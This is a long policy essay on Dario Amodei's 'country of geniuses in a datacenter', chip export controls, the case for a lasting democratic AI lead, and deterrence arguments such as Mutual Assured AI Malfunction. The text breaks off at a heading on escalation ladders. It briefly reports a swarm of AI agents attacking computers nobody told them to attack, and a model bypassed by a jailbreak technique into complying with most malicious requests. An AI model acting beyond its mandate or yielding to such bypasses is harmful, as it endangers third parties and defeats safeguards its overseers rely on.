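# Amodei's "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and the question of one AI superpower or two

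## What Amodei means by a country of geniuses, and the two worlds he describes

"Country of geniuses in a datacenter" is Dario Amodei's phrase for many copies of a very capable AI system running at once. Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. He introduced the phrase in October 2024 in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay on the good that AI might do in medicine, poor countries and politics. He used it again in January 2025 in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, where he argued that the supply of computer chips would determine whether only the United States and its allies had such systems or whether China had them too. Amodei has a commercial interest in export controls on chips because they hold back Chinese companies that compete with Anthropic. He denies that the controls are a way to "duck the competition".

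### The definition of powerful AI

Amodei avoids the usual term, artificial general intelligence or AGI, which he finds imprecise and weighed down with science fiction. He writes "powerful AI" instead, and gives it six properties. He repeated the list in *The Adolescence of Technology*, his January 2026 essay on the dangers of AI. Shortened, it runs as follows:

1. The model is more intelligent than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields that matter, including biology, programming, mathematics and writing. It can prove unsolved theorems, write extremely good novels and build difficult software from nothing.
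2. It has every interface that a person working remotely has: text, audio, video, mouse, keyboard, internet. Through these it can order materials, direct experiments or instruct people, and it does all this better than the most capable humans.
3. It takes on tasks that last hours, days or weeks and gets on with them alone, as a good employee would, asking questions where it needs to.
4. It has no body, but it can operate existing tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. In theory it could design new ones for itself.
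5. The computers that trained it can afterwards run millions of copies of it, and it takes in information and acts at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.
6. The copies can work separately on unrelated tasks or together, as human colleagues do, perhaps with extra training for some groups in particular jobs.

A system with only the first four properties would be one brilliant remote worker. Speed, numbers and cooperation make the country.

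The models of late 2026 fit part of this description. They exceed the standard in mathematics, where Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a problem open since 1859, in November, as Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* (2026). They are close to it in programming, and Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026 that models now write most of the code at major AI companies. There is no comparably strong evidence that a model outdoes the best biologists or novelists. Models have the interfaces he describes, but not superhuman skill in every use of them. Operating equipment through a computer is a small further step for a system that can already use one. The models can work alone for days but probably not weeks. In Huxiu's *Anthropic核心技术负责人称蒸馏会毁掉前沿研发，中美AI竞赛不会单边暂停* (2026), a Chinese write-up of a podcast, Anthropic's Sholto Douglas describes models that do one to two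 days of work alone, like a junior member of the team. Models were already fast enough by 2024, when Amodei noted that they read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in about twenty. He expected the clusters of about 2027 to make millions of copies possible. Copies already work in groups, sometimes in ways nobody intended. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei describes an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computers that nobody had told them to attack. He does not think anyone has reached powerful AI yet. In June he expected it if current trends held for "a year or two longer".

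### How large the country is

The definition specifies only "millions" of copies, and Amodei has since given several different numbers. In February 2025 he asked Jordan Schneider, host of the podcast ChinaTalk, to picture 10 million people, each a Nobel laureate in any field. He gave another estimate at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 20 January 2026, in the interview behind Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). PC Gamer's *'I think this is crazy'* quotes him as saying "100,000" and then 100 million, the figure that TechRadar also reported. Six days later, *The Adolescence of Technology* put the number at 50 million. By June 2026 Amodei was using 100 million again and dividing the geniuses by task, with 10 million each for military strategy, drone manufacture, weapons research, intelligence work and general science, "and so on".

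He uses these figures for a thought experiment ("Imagine, say, 50 million people") and derives none of them. But in the *Fortune* headline for Quiroz-Gutierrez's *‘Country of geniuses in a data center’* (2026), the 50 million became a forecast about every AI cluster (a large group of connected computers that trains or runs AI).

The numbers in the definition do lead to much the same range, by a sum that Amodei does not do himself. Take one million copies. If each thinks at 10 times human speed, together they get through 10 million person-years of thinking in a calendar year. At 100 times human speed they get through 100 million. Five million copies would make it 50 to 500 million. (This compares a copy with a person who thinks around the clock. A full-time employee works about 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year, so in working years the totals are some four times higher.)

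It is less clear whether Amodei's headcounts already include the speed. On ChinaTalk, they could. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he counts speed separately, describing 50 million people who each take ten cognitive actions for every one of ours, which comes to 500 million person-years a year. In the same passage, he describes AI systems running "hundreds of times faster than humans", which exceeds both that tenfold speed and the 10 to 100 times in his definition. I would treat all of these figures as accurate to within a factor of ten at best.

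Person-years of thought are also a poor measure of results, as Amodei points out in *Machines of Loving Grace*. More thinking helps little when something else is in short supply, just as hiring pilots helps little when an air force has run out of planes. Cell cultures take days or weeks to grow and animal experiments take months, however clever the experimenter. He therefore guesses that biology would speed up about tenfold, so that 50 to 100 years of progress would take 5 to 10, and he is very sceptical that a century of it could fit into one year. The contest between states depends a good deal on whether designing and building weapons is more like mathematics, which is nearly all thinking, or more like biology. Amodei does not address this in his essay on chips.

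### Compute, training and running a model

Compute means computing power, most of which comes from specialised chips. A model needs it for both training and inference. What a model can do depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers. Training adjusts the weights as a cluster of chips processes enormous amounts of text, and then practice tasks, for weeks or months. Inference means running the model, using the finished weights to answer a question or do a job. One running copy needs only a small fraction of the cluster that trained it, so the same machines can train a model and then run millions of copies of it.

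The final training run is only part of what a model costs. In written testimony to the science committee of the US House of Representatives, Gregory Allen said the advertised cost of a model by the Chinese company DeepSeek left out hundreds of earlier experiments, the fine-tuning after the main run, and inference. So a country short of chips is limited to testing fewer ideas, training smaller models and running fewer copies of them.

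Amodei wrote his essay in response to DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025. The model came close to American ones in some respects and had reportedly cost far less. The share price of Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, fell about 17 percent, and some people concluded that chip controls had failed or no longer mattered. Amodei starts his reply with two patterns. First, more compute in training gives steadily better results. In his made-up example, a $1 million model solves 20 percent of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40 percent and a $100 million model 60 percent. Second, engineers keep finding savings, so a given level of ability gets cheaper, he guesses by a factor of about four each year. He argued that DeepSeek's low cost was roughly on that trend. He also argued that companies put the savings into smarter models and spend as much as before or more, so better methods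 don't reduce the demand for chips.

His two regularities imply, though he does not spell this out, that a rival with a tenth of the leader's compute would reach any given level of ability about 20 months after the leader, provided it learns of the same savings. That is how long methods take to improve tenfold if they improve fourfold each year. On these numbers, a shortage of chips delays a country, and how much the shortage matters depends on what the leader can do in those 20 months.

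### What a pole is

In international relations, polarity is the number of great powers in the world, meaning states whose overall strength is much greater than that of the rest. Scholars usually describe Europe before 1914 as multipolar, the Cold War as bipolar and the years after the Soviet collapse as unipolar, with the United States as the only pole.

Scholars count poles by looking at armies, economies, population and technology together, but Amodei counts who has powerful AI, and he treats "the US and its allies" as a single pole. A China without powerful AI would still have nuclear weapons and the large industrial base that he mentions. So his unipolar world is unipolar in the ordinary sense only if a lead in AI turns into a lead in power generally.

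He also counts states, although companies build the models. On ChinaTalk he estimated that three to five companies in the United States and one in China could make frontier models or something near them. He doesn't see this as already a world of several poles, because one law can bind all the American companies. If Congress passes a safety rule, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic must all follow it, and each knows that the others must. He sees no such authority between the United States and China, only "Hobbesian international anarchy". That is a fair reason to count states when the subject is rivalry and war, but it leaves largely open who would be in charge inside the winning country. At Davos Amodei spoke of the geniuses as "under the control of one country or another", but in June 2026 he wrote that AI may soon be too capable to entrust fully to either governments or companies.

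### The two worlds

The argument takes up less than a page of *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. Amodei writes that spending on training will keep rising until there is AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things". This is looser than the Nobel-laureate standard in his definition, but he treats the two as the same. He expects this to take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and thinks it is most likely to happen in 2026 or 2027. Several American companies will "definitely" have the chips, so the remaining question is whether China will too.

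If China also gets millions of chips, the world is bipolar. The United States and China both have their AI geniuses and see extremely rapid advances in science and technology. Amodei doubts that this balance would last. Even if the two countries' AI systems were equally good, he thinks China could probably direct more talent, capital and attention to military uses. Combined with China's industry and its "military-strategic advantages", which he does not list, this could help China take a commanding lead, "not just for AI but for everything".

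If China does not get the chips, only the United States and its allies have such models, and the world is unipolar, "at least temporarily". Amodei says it is unclear whether this would last, but the early lead might grow into a durable one because AI systems can eventually help make smarter AI systems. This outcome is close to the goal of the "entente strategy" he proposed in *Machines of Loving Grace*, in which a coalition of democracies seeks a clear advantage in AI. He adds in a footnote that he wants to deny China military dominance, not the medical and scientific benefits of AI.

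Amodei argues that export controls, meaning American and allied limits on selling advanced chips abroad, will decide which of the two worlds comes about. He writes that well-enforced controls are "the only thing" that can keep China from getting millions of chips. He dismisses smuggling and domestic production as alternative sources, because smugglers can hide a billion dollars' worth of chips but hardly ten or a hundred billion, and China's own chips will not compete with American ones any time soon.

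Amodei is firm about his premises and cautious about the outcomes. He treats America's chips as definite and chip controls as the only thing that can work, but he calls a lasting American lead a "possibility" and says it "might" happen. He words China's lead in the bipolar world slightly more strongly, calling its military focus "likely" before saying that it "could" produce a lead. The summary that chip controls lead to lasting American dominance leaves out most of these hedges.

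Amodei's argument depends more on when powerful AI arrives than it first seems to. On ChinaTalk he accepted that China would probably catch up in chips over 10 to 15 years, but called that span "almost irrelevant" because the critical period would be 2026, 2027 or at the latest 2030. If powerful AI came in 2040, the export controls that began in 2022 might have achieved nothing except to spur China to build its own chip industry. So far his timetable has slipped a little. Two more years from June 2026 would end in mid-2028, just outside the window he gave in January 2025 but well before 2030, the outer limit he gave on ChinaTalk.

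Outcomes between the two worlds are also possible. China might have several hundred thousand good chips, or a million worse ones, and run a year behind with fewer copies. Amodei's remarks on ChinaTalk fit this picture better than his essay does. He speaks there of the United States being perhaps two years ahead and spending six months of that lead on making its systems safe. Soon after the essay came out, 404 Media objected that an American AI dystopia and a Chinese one "aren't really the only choices available to us". By September 2026 Amodei himself was proposing an option that the two worlds had left out. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* he calls for AI companies to slow the growth of their models' abilities, and for democratic governments to try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

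Amodei's January 2025 argument depends on five claims, some more important than others. Without the claim about China's military focus, he would still want a lead, because it gives the leader time for safety work. The claim about chips is essential, because without it he would have no grounds to hope for a unipolar world.

- A temporary lead in AI can become a lasting one, because AI helps to build better AI.
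- The number of chips a country has decides whether it gets powerful AI, and export controls can keep China's number low enough for long enough.
- A large lead in AI brings military dominance, and with it a lead in everything else.
- Two AI powers of about equal strength would not stay in balance.
- Parity would favour China, because China would put more of its talent and money into military uses.

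## The case for a lasting lead by democracies

Amodei's preference for a unipolar world comes from a view he set out in *Machines of Loving Grace*, before he wrote about DeepSeek. He argued that powerful AI would tend to improve health and reduce poverty, but he saw no strong reason to expect it to favour democracy or peace, since it can help both sides in a conflict. He thought it might even help autocrats more, because they rely on propaganda and surveillance and AI is likely to be good at both.

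Amodei went further in *The Adolescence of Technology*, arguing that AI would remove a limit on dictators. A dictator today needs people to carry out orders, and most people will refuse orders they find too inhumane. With AI to carry out the orders instead, a government would be very hard to overthrow for a population without powerful AI of its own. Even if several powers had equally good AI and none could conquer the others, each could still oppress its own people, as in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.

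Amodei doesn't fully trust democracies. Among the actors that might use AI to seize power, he ranks the Chinese Communist Party first, democracies with strong AI second, undemocratic countries that host large data centres third, and AI companies fourth. He would forbid democratic governments to use AI for mass surveillance or mass propaganda at home. He still favours a democratic lead because he expects someone to have these tools first and thinks elected governments are the least dangerous candidates.

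### The entente strategy

An entente is an understanding between states that is looser than a formal alliance. Amodei took the name for his strategy from the title of a forthcoming paper by RAND, an American research organisation that does much of its work for the US government. Under this strategy, a coalition of democracies gets ahead by securing its supply chain, building larger AI systems quickly, and blocking or delaying its adversaries' access to chips and the machines that make them. It uses its AI to gain "robust military superiority", which Amodei calls the stick. The carrot is a share in the benefits of powerful AI, offered to more and more countries in return for supporting the coalition's efforts to promote democracy. He compares this offer to Atoms for Peace, the 1950s American programme that offered other countries civilian nuclear technology.

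As more countries accept, the coalition's worst adversaries become isolated. Eventually they do better by taking the same deal, which means giving up the competition, receiving the benefits and avoiding a fight with a stronger opponent. Amodei hoped that this could lead to an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union broke up. A short lead ("even just a temporary one") could be enough if the coalition used it well. The physicist Max Tegmark wrote in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that others privately described the strategy more bluntly, as "hegemony" or "crush China".

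Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June 2026, gives more detail on what the coalition's members would do. They would share chips and chip-making equipment freely among themselves and deny both to adversaries. They would also agree on common safety rules, align their procedures for approving new drugs, and defend one another with AI-run cyberdefences, drones and shared intelligence.

The condition for joining had also changed, from supporting the promotion of democracy in 2024 to meeting the coalition's standards in 2026, which include rejecting AI-powered repression. Members would keep full authority over their own affairs. Amodei wanted to start with democracies and then admit countries that were "less naturally aligned", ideally until the whole world had joined. This gives an undemocratic government a clearer way to join than the 2024 version did, though one that relies on mass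 surveillance would still have to give it up. The plan reminded some outsiders of the Cold War, as in The Decoder's headline *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

Anthropic cannot guarantee coalition members access to American AI, because the US government can cut it off. Amodei published the essay on 11 June. The next day, the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). A country that joined the coalition to get American AI would have to trust the US government not to do this again.

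### A lead as time for safety

Amodei had warned for years that a race to build AI would be dangerous. On ChinaTalk in February 2025, Jordan Schneider asked him how he had come to favour measures against a rival, and Amodei replied that the danger is greatest when the rivals are evenly matched. If the United States and China are level, the next model has such economic and military value to each that both will rationally keep going unless they see very strong evidence of danger. The race also undermines American safety laws, because opponents of AI legislation argue that China will jump ahead if the United States slows itself down. Amodei called that argument "absolutely correct". At parity, the United States has to worry both that Chinese systems are unsafe and that China will use them to dominate it.

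A lead would ease this dilemma. If the United States is two years ahead, it can spend six months making sure its own systems are safe and still be 18 months ahead. It can get such a lead by speeding up or by holding China back. Speeding up leaves less time to be careful, which defeats part of the purpose. Holding China back widens the gap without reducing that time, which is why Amodei emphasizes export controls so much. He said the plan "may be futile". In January 2026 he claimed only that it would allow a "slight moderation" in the pace of development.

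American companies also race one another, and Amodei relies on laws that bind them all to make them use the time a lead provides. He said on ChinaTalk that even the threat of a law helps, because when one company voluntarily adopts a safety practice, companies that haven't adopted it look irresponsible and attract regulators' attention. In *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, a March 2025 talk at the Council on Foreign Relations, he gave the example of Anthropic's responsible scaling policy, which requires stricter safeguards for more capable models. Other companies published similar policies within months.

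No higher law binds the United States and China, so they can only rely on treaties. On ChinaTalk, Amodei guessed that treaties might make things "10% safer", which he thought worth having. He sees more hope for narrow agreements, for example against biological weapons, since dictators don't want bioterrorism either. Convincing evidence that AI was about to endanger civilisation might change both governments' calculations, and he told people who want a pause that producing it should be their first task. He has since become more willing to try, as his September 2026 proposal to slow the frontier shows.

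The buffer argument is weakest where it assumes that companies would use the extra time for safety. Export controls don't make an American company spend six months on safety. That would take a domestic law, and Amodei complained in January 2026 that American policymakers had largely rejected his proposals for both chip controls and AI regulation. If the United States adopted the controls without the law, it might extend its lead without becoming more careful.

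The buffer also has to be large enough. Six months is a quarter of a two-year lead, but in May 2026 Anthropic estimated the actual American lead at "at least several months", so a six-month pause could have used up all of it. Theft could eliminate a lead of any size. Amodei told ChinaTalk that keeping foreign governments from stealing the best models for two years would be "quite challenging". He hoped for help from American counterintelligence and from the models themselves as they got better at cybersecurity. He thought a thief could run a stolen model fairly easily but would find it considerably harder to develop the next one from it.

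### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May of that year, turned these ideas into a programme. Anthropic divides the competition between the United States and China into four fronts:

- **Intelligence:** which countries develop the most capable models.
- **Domestic adoption:** which countries make the best use of AI in business and government.
- **Global distribution:** whose chips and models the world economy runs on.
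- **Resilience:** which countries stay politically stable while AI changes their economies.

Anthropic considers intelligence the most important front, because better models also help a country on the others. But a country with slightly worse models could still come out ahead if it put them to use faster and sold them more cheaply. The company also lists resilience as a front but doesn't discuss it further.

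It argues that Chinese companies have stayed close for two reasons besides their own talent. They get American chips by smuggling them or renting them in other countries, and they use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. Anthropic says Chinese laboratories open thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect those outputs. If the United States and its allies stopped both practices, it "may be possible to lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months.

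In the first scenario, American models in 2028 are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones, and the lead is growing. When an American company makes a large advance that year, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. Democracies use the interval to set rules for AI and repair weaknesses in their computer networks. Most of the world runs on American AI, and Chinese companies have few customers outside a small group of autocracies. The American advantage deters aggression and gives Washington leverage to seek Beijing's cooperation on AI governance and trade.

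In the second scenario, the United States leaves the gaps open or loosens its controls. Chinese models are a few months behind, but the Chinese government has pushed the economy and the armed forces to use them. Chinese military hackers have broken into more of the world's critical infrastructure. Huawei and Alibaba run data centres in many countries, especially poorer ones. They fill these with older Chinese chips, which China can spare because it uses American chips at home. Their models are second-tier but cheap and good enough.

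The full scenario is milder than Anthropic's summary of it, in which Chinese firms end up "even overtaking America". In the full version they never do, and China gains its advantages through adoption and exports. On the first front, the second scenario is close to how things already stood in May 2026. The two scenarios explain Anthropic's position well, but they aren't evidence for it, and they leave out some possibilities that are awkward for it. Neither includes Chinese laboratories keeping up despite tighter American controls, or an American government misusing its lead, although Amodei ranks democracies second among the actors he fears.

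The company offers evidence that Chinese laboratories take fewer precautions. As of 2025, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that tests models, tested DeepSeek's R1-0528 with a common technique for bypassing safeguards. The model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models. These figures are a reason to prefer that American companies lead, but they don't show that a close race makes companies careless, which is the claim the buffer argument depends on.

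Anthropic's most concrete example of the benefit of a short lead is its own Mythos Preview, a model that can find weaknesses in software and combine them into attacks. In April 2026 Anthropic gave access only to selected partners. One of them, the team behind the Firefox web browser, fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to break into American infrastructure before anyone had fixed such bugs. At least in cybersecurity, a lead of a few months can matter even if it doesn't bring the leader close to dominance.

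Anthropic expects "an ongoing contest for advantage", not a race with a finish line after which one side has won for good. Yet it also calls 2026 a likely "breakaway opportunity" and describes the lead and the coalition as strengthening each other. These statements are compatible, because a contest can go on indefinitely while one side loses any real chance of catching up. Anthropic therefore concedes less to China by rejecting a finish line than it first appears to.

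### From sole possession to a wide lead

"Unipolar" has come to mean a wide lead. In January 2025, Amodei used it for a world in which China had no powerful AI, but in Anthropic's preferred future for 2028, China gets equivalent systems a year or two later.

The change is smaller than it sounds, because a country that is two years ahead when it first builds powerful AI will be the only one to have it for two years. The change began about a week after the January essay, when Amodei said on ChinaTalk that a gap of more than two years "isn't feasible". In February 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that he expected AI to spread eventually and that "the other side is always catching up". That is hard to reconcile with the growing lead in his company's paper three months later. Which view is right depends largely on how much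 AI speeds up the development of better AI.

The aim of a lead has changed less than its expected size. In a statement on the Paris AI summit of February 2025, Anthropic wanted to ensure that authoritarian countries did not use AI to establish "global military dominance", and a footnote to Amodei's January essay gives the same goal. A lead of one or two years may be enough to prevent such dominance, but it is less clear that it would give democracies dominance of their own. In June 2026 Amodei compared a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing US Marines of the Second World War. He had earlier said on ChinaTalk that the gap could be two years at most.

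### What democracies would do with a stronger hand

Patel asked Amodei why the United States and China shouldn't both have a country of geniuses. Amodei answered that the two might not deter each other reliably, and that half of a divided world could end up under a totalitarian government that nobody could remove. Patel objected that this was an argument against letting AI spread at all. Amodei accepted that governments would get it in the end, but said that "the initial conditions matter".

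Amodei expects that at some moment, or over some short period, AI will give one country or coalition a large advantage in national security, perhaps the ability to see into every computer system that lacks an equally good defence. He thinks everyone will then understand that the world has changed, and that a negotiation will follow, openly or tacitly, over the rules for living with powerful AI. He wants democracies to hold "the stronger hand" in that negotiation, but not to announce that they are in charge. He told Patel that there are extreme actions democracies would refuse to take, and that "it's not right to take complete control anyway". He had said much the same on ChinaTalk, where he doubted that trying to crush America's adversaries would work.

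Amodei's other remarks suggest some terms, though he gave Patel no list. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he proposes an international taboo on the worst uses of AI, including large-scale surveillance, mass propaganda and certain offensive uses of autonomous weapons. In some cases he would treat these as crimes against humanity. In return, China could have many of the benefits of AI. He said on ChinaTalk that American companies could rent China time on their models to develop cancer drugs or produce energy more efficiently, and block requests about hydrogen bombs or how to find nuclear submarines. He told Patel that selling cures to authoritarian countries would be fine, but not chips or data centres.

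Such a deal would be hard to maintain because the democracies' leverage shrinks as China catches up. Once the lead had gone, China would need other reasons to keep honouring the terms. Amodei himself argues for the buffer because no authority can hold the two states to a promise. He doesn't explain why rules agreed under pressure would hold better than rules agreed at parity.

Patel doubted that there would be a decisive moment. Three years earlier he had kept asking Amodei about a turning point two or three years away, and by 2026 he thought those questions had aged poorly. AI had kept improving, and more people had it. If that continues, there may never be a moment when one side can use its stronger position. Amodei admitted that he didn't know what the critical moment would be or whether there would be only one.

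Their sharpest exchange was about whether autocracy has any place in a world with powerful AI. Patel quoted a line from *The Adolescence of Technology*, that "autocracy is simply not a form of government that people can accept". He took it to mean that the Chinese Communist Party could not be allowed to survive and that the leading country would decide which governments could exist. Amodei replied that he had been exploring a stronger position than his own. That is fair, since he introduces the passage as "an even stronger version" of his argument for a taboo. His own view was that democracies should check authoritarian governments and limit their power. He told Patel that a commitment to overthrow them all would immediately push them into dangerous actions and might be impossible to carry out.

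Amodei did not rule out the stronger view, saying that it "may end up being the right view" or may be too extreme. He hopes dictatorship will become "morally obsolete", much as feudalism stopped working once countries industrialised. Patel pointed out that democracy might be the system that stops working, and Amodei agreed that it could go either way. A Chinese official would learn from the interview that Amodei doesn't want to overthrow the Party now but hasn't decided whether he would want to later.

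Patel also defended trade with autocracies. He thought engaging with China in the 1970s and 1980s had been right because it left more than a billion people much better off, even though the state remained authoritarian. Amodei answered that powerful AI will make economic growth easy while political freedom will still be hard to achieve, so he would give up some gains from trade to protect that freedom. His argument is reasonable if growth becomes that easy, but most of the people who would forgo those gains live in China and have no say in the decision.

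### Aschenbrenner and other supporters

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, made this case before Amodei did. He published *Situational Awareness* on 4 June 2024, four months before *Machines of Loving Grace*. According to Lawfare's summary, he expected artificial general intelligence as soon as 2027 and thought that "the free world's very survival" was at stake. He argued that the first country to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, would gain a decisive economic and military advantage.

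Aschenbrenner also made the buffer argument in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, where he wrote that "every month of lead will matter for safety". He argued that in a tight race each side would abandon caution for fear that the other would win, while a "healthy lead" would leave the democracies some margin for error. He wanted the US government to take over the leading AI laboratories, whereas Amodei's coalition relies on private companies working closely with governments.

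In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Philipp Dubach checked the forecasts Aschenbrenner had attached dates to and found them more convincing on computing and energy than on political coalitions. Aschenbrenner had expected governments to treat AI as a matter of national security, but commercial deals and looser export controls followed. This matters for Amodei's strategy, which depends on the same governments acting together and putting security ahead of sales.

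The case has support in Washington. Amodei wrote an article on export controls with Matt Pottinger, who was deputy national security adviser in Donald Trump's first term, and he told Patel that almost everyone in Congress, in both parties, agreed with him about chips. Chip sales went ahead anyway, he said, "because there's so much money riding on it".

### Anthropic's commercial interest

Critics also commonly object that Amodei himself has a financial motive. In early 2025 the newsletter genaiassembling argued in *Why is Anthropic's CEO so hostile towards DeepSeek and Chinese AI?* that his essay on DeepSeek was a defence of his business. Anthropic charged more for access to its models than anyone else, while DeepSeek was among the cheapest. Anthropic had bet on ever more computing power, and DeepSeek seemed to have found a cheaper way. DeepSeek had also released a reasoning model, which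 works through a problem in steps before it answers, when Anthropic had none. A year later The Decoder reported that critics accused Anthropic of stoking fears to limit competition, and that others pointed to its $200 million contract with the Pentagon.

The newsletter also accuses Amodei of contradicting himself, since he called DeepSeek's threat to American leadership overstated and then demanded stricter controls to stop China. This part of the criticism is weak, because Amodei argued that DeepSeek had done about as well as expected with tens of thousands of chips, and that the danger would come if China got millions.

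The charge of self-interest is harder to dismiss, and Anthropic's 2028 paper strengthens it. Anthropic recommends a future in which a few American companies make all the best models and Chinese firms have almost no foreign customers. That future would benefit Anthropic even if the company is wrong that it would benefit democracies. In the paper, Anthropic also asks Congress to make clear that distillation attacks are illegal, which would protect the company's own products.

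Amodei has answered the general suspicion several times. When the moderator of the CFR talk suggested that a cynic would call Anthropic's mission marketing, he said the company had held back the first version of Claude for about six months, shortly before ChatGPT came out, because it was unsure of the model's safety and didn't want to start a race. He believes Anthropic lost real business as a result. In January 2026 he wrote that Anthropic supports export controls and AI regulation because they are in the public interest, even when the government disagrees. He has also directed suspicion at the other side, telling Patel that the case for chip controls is very clear and that he would "politely" call the counterarguments "fishy".

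The delay to Claude is decent evidence that Anthropic will sometimes give up revenue for safety. It is little help in judging the company's support for export controls, which serve both its interests and its stated principles. A better test is what Anthropic supports when the two conflict, as with regulation that binds it along with its competitors, or the slowdown Amodei called for in September 2026, which would cost Anthropic sales if all companies took part. Neither example settles what his motives are. But Anthropic's commercial interest is a good reason to seek outside confirmation of claims that rest on its own data, such as how much Chinese laboratories gain by copying its models.

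## The case for two powers that deter each other

Amodei would trust a coalition of democracies with a large lead in AI, but others wouldn't trust anyone with one. They argue that rivals will fight to stop any state from becoming too powerful to challenge, and that a state that got there anyway would face no check on what it did next. They think two powers would be safer, provided each was too strong for the other to dominate. The argument is much older than AI, and its best-known version is about the Cold War.

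### Two great powers, several, or one

Kenneth Waltz, an American political scientist, argued in "The Stability of a Bipolar World" (1964) that two great powers are less likely to stumble into a major war than several are. He explained in *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory* (1988) that an aggressor facing several powers can hope they will fail to unite, as German leaders did before both world wars. Allies of equal strength can also drag one another into a war. In 1914 Germany had to follow Austria-Hungary into war, because Austria-Hungary's collapse would have left Germany alone in the middle of Europe.

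Two powers are less likely than several to misjudge the threats they face. Each knows who threatens it and that no ally will deal with the threat for it, so each watches the other constantly and reacts at once. Waltz added in 2000 that uncertainty about relative strength grows with the number of powers. Two powers can also restrain their allies. When Britain and France attacked Egypt in 1956, the United States could put Britain under heavy financial pressure because it did not need either country for its own survival.

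The typical mistake of two powers is to overreact. Waltz thought this "the lesser evil" because at worst it wastes money on weapons and leads to limited wars. But Korea and Vietnam were limited wars of the Cold War, and they killed millions of people, so overreaction is a lesser evil only compared with a world war.

Waltz compared two powers with several, not with one. But he also thought that a state that grows too strong frightens others into arming and joining forces against it, as they did against Louis XIV, Napoleon, Wilhelm II and Hitler. In *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (1999), William Wohlforth disagreed, at least about the United States after the Soviet collapse. He argued that American dominance was both durable and peaceful, and that the main threat to it was American withdrawal from world affairs. In his view, states don't fight over world leadership when only one could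 win, the leader can calm regional disputes before they turn into arms races, and weaker states side with the leader because they would lose too much by opposing it.

The United States was often at war in those years. In *Unrest Assured*, Monteiro counted 46 years of war in the country's history to 2011, 13 of them in the 22 years after 1989. On those figures, it was at war in about 15 percent of the years before 1989 and 59 percent of the years afterwards. All the wars after 1989 were against much weaker opponents, and Monteiro accepts that great powers cannot fight each other when there is only one. Wohlforth could therefore be right about great-power war even though the period was not peaceful. Monteiro does not claim that two powers would have done better.

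The American dominance that Wohlforth described had limits that an AI monopoly might not have. China and Russia kept nuclear weapons and could deter an American attack. Monteiro says his theory doesn't cover a hegemon, which he defines as a state that controls the foreign conduct of all others. The 1990s are a reasonable guide to a world in which the United States is a year or two ahead in AI, but a poor guide to one in which it could disarm every other country.

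Waltz's case has its own weaknesses. It rests mainly on the Cold War, and he gave nuclear weapons much of the credit for the peace. He also thought it helped that the American and Soviet economies had little to do with each other. The United States and China, however, trade heavily, and both buy chips from Taiwan. In 1964 Waltz counted peaceful adjustment as part of stability, but he later called this a mistake and used "stable" only for a system that lasts.

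### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known attempt to apply deterrence to AI is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which appeared two months after Amodei's essay on chips. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They argued that any state that came close to dominance through AI would provoke its rivals to sabotage its projects. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

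Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence and China is far behind. The Americans may be able to dictate terms to China if they keep control of it, and everyone is in danger if they don't. China's survival is at risk either way, so it has a strong reason to disable the project before it succeeds. It also has the means, because the largest data centres are hard to hide and even harder to defend. American leaders can foresee this, so they hold back. The United States would respond the same way to a Chinese bid for dominance.

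Hendrycks and colleagues believe this is already the situation, whether or not governments have noticed. They think deterrence requires both sides to recognise how exposed they are, but not a treaty. The result might be a stalemate that delays superintelligence and makes a loss of control less likely.

Their main target is a proposal by the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, for an AI version of the Manhattan Project. They imagine its chips and researchers gathered in a desert compound. They argue that satellites would spot it, that a large fraction of the best researchers would be Chinese nationals, and that China would not simply wait for the result.

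Amodei's plans come close to what MAIM is meant to deter, though he has not proposed a compound or a takeover. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a later reply to critics, quotes his remark that a temporary lead could become "a durable advantage" as evidence that AI companies intend to let AI develop its own successors. Hendrycks and Khoja write that states could easily justify disrupting a rival's attempt to build an exclusive country of geniuses. Amodei wants a lead as a margin for safety, but Beijing could see it as the start of a bid for dominance.

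The size of the lead matters more than who reaches superintelligence first. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the American AI policy institute IAPS, argues that China would probably keep its standing if its AI stayed nearly as good as America's, even if the United States reached superintelligence a week earlier. By this reasoning, chip controls that widen the gap also give China more reason for sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues nevertheless support strict controls, mainly to keep chips away from terrorists and small hostile states. They say little about this tension, although one of their examples concerns chips smuggled to China through Singapore.

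### The escalation ladder and its conditions

Hendrycks and colleagues give an example of an escalation ladder, a series of increasingly severe actions that a state could take against a rival's project:

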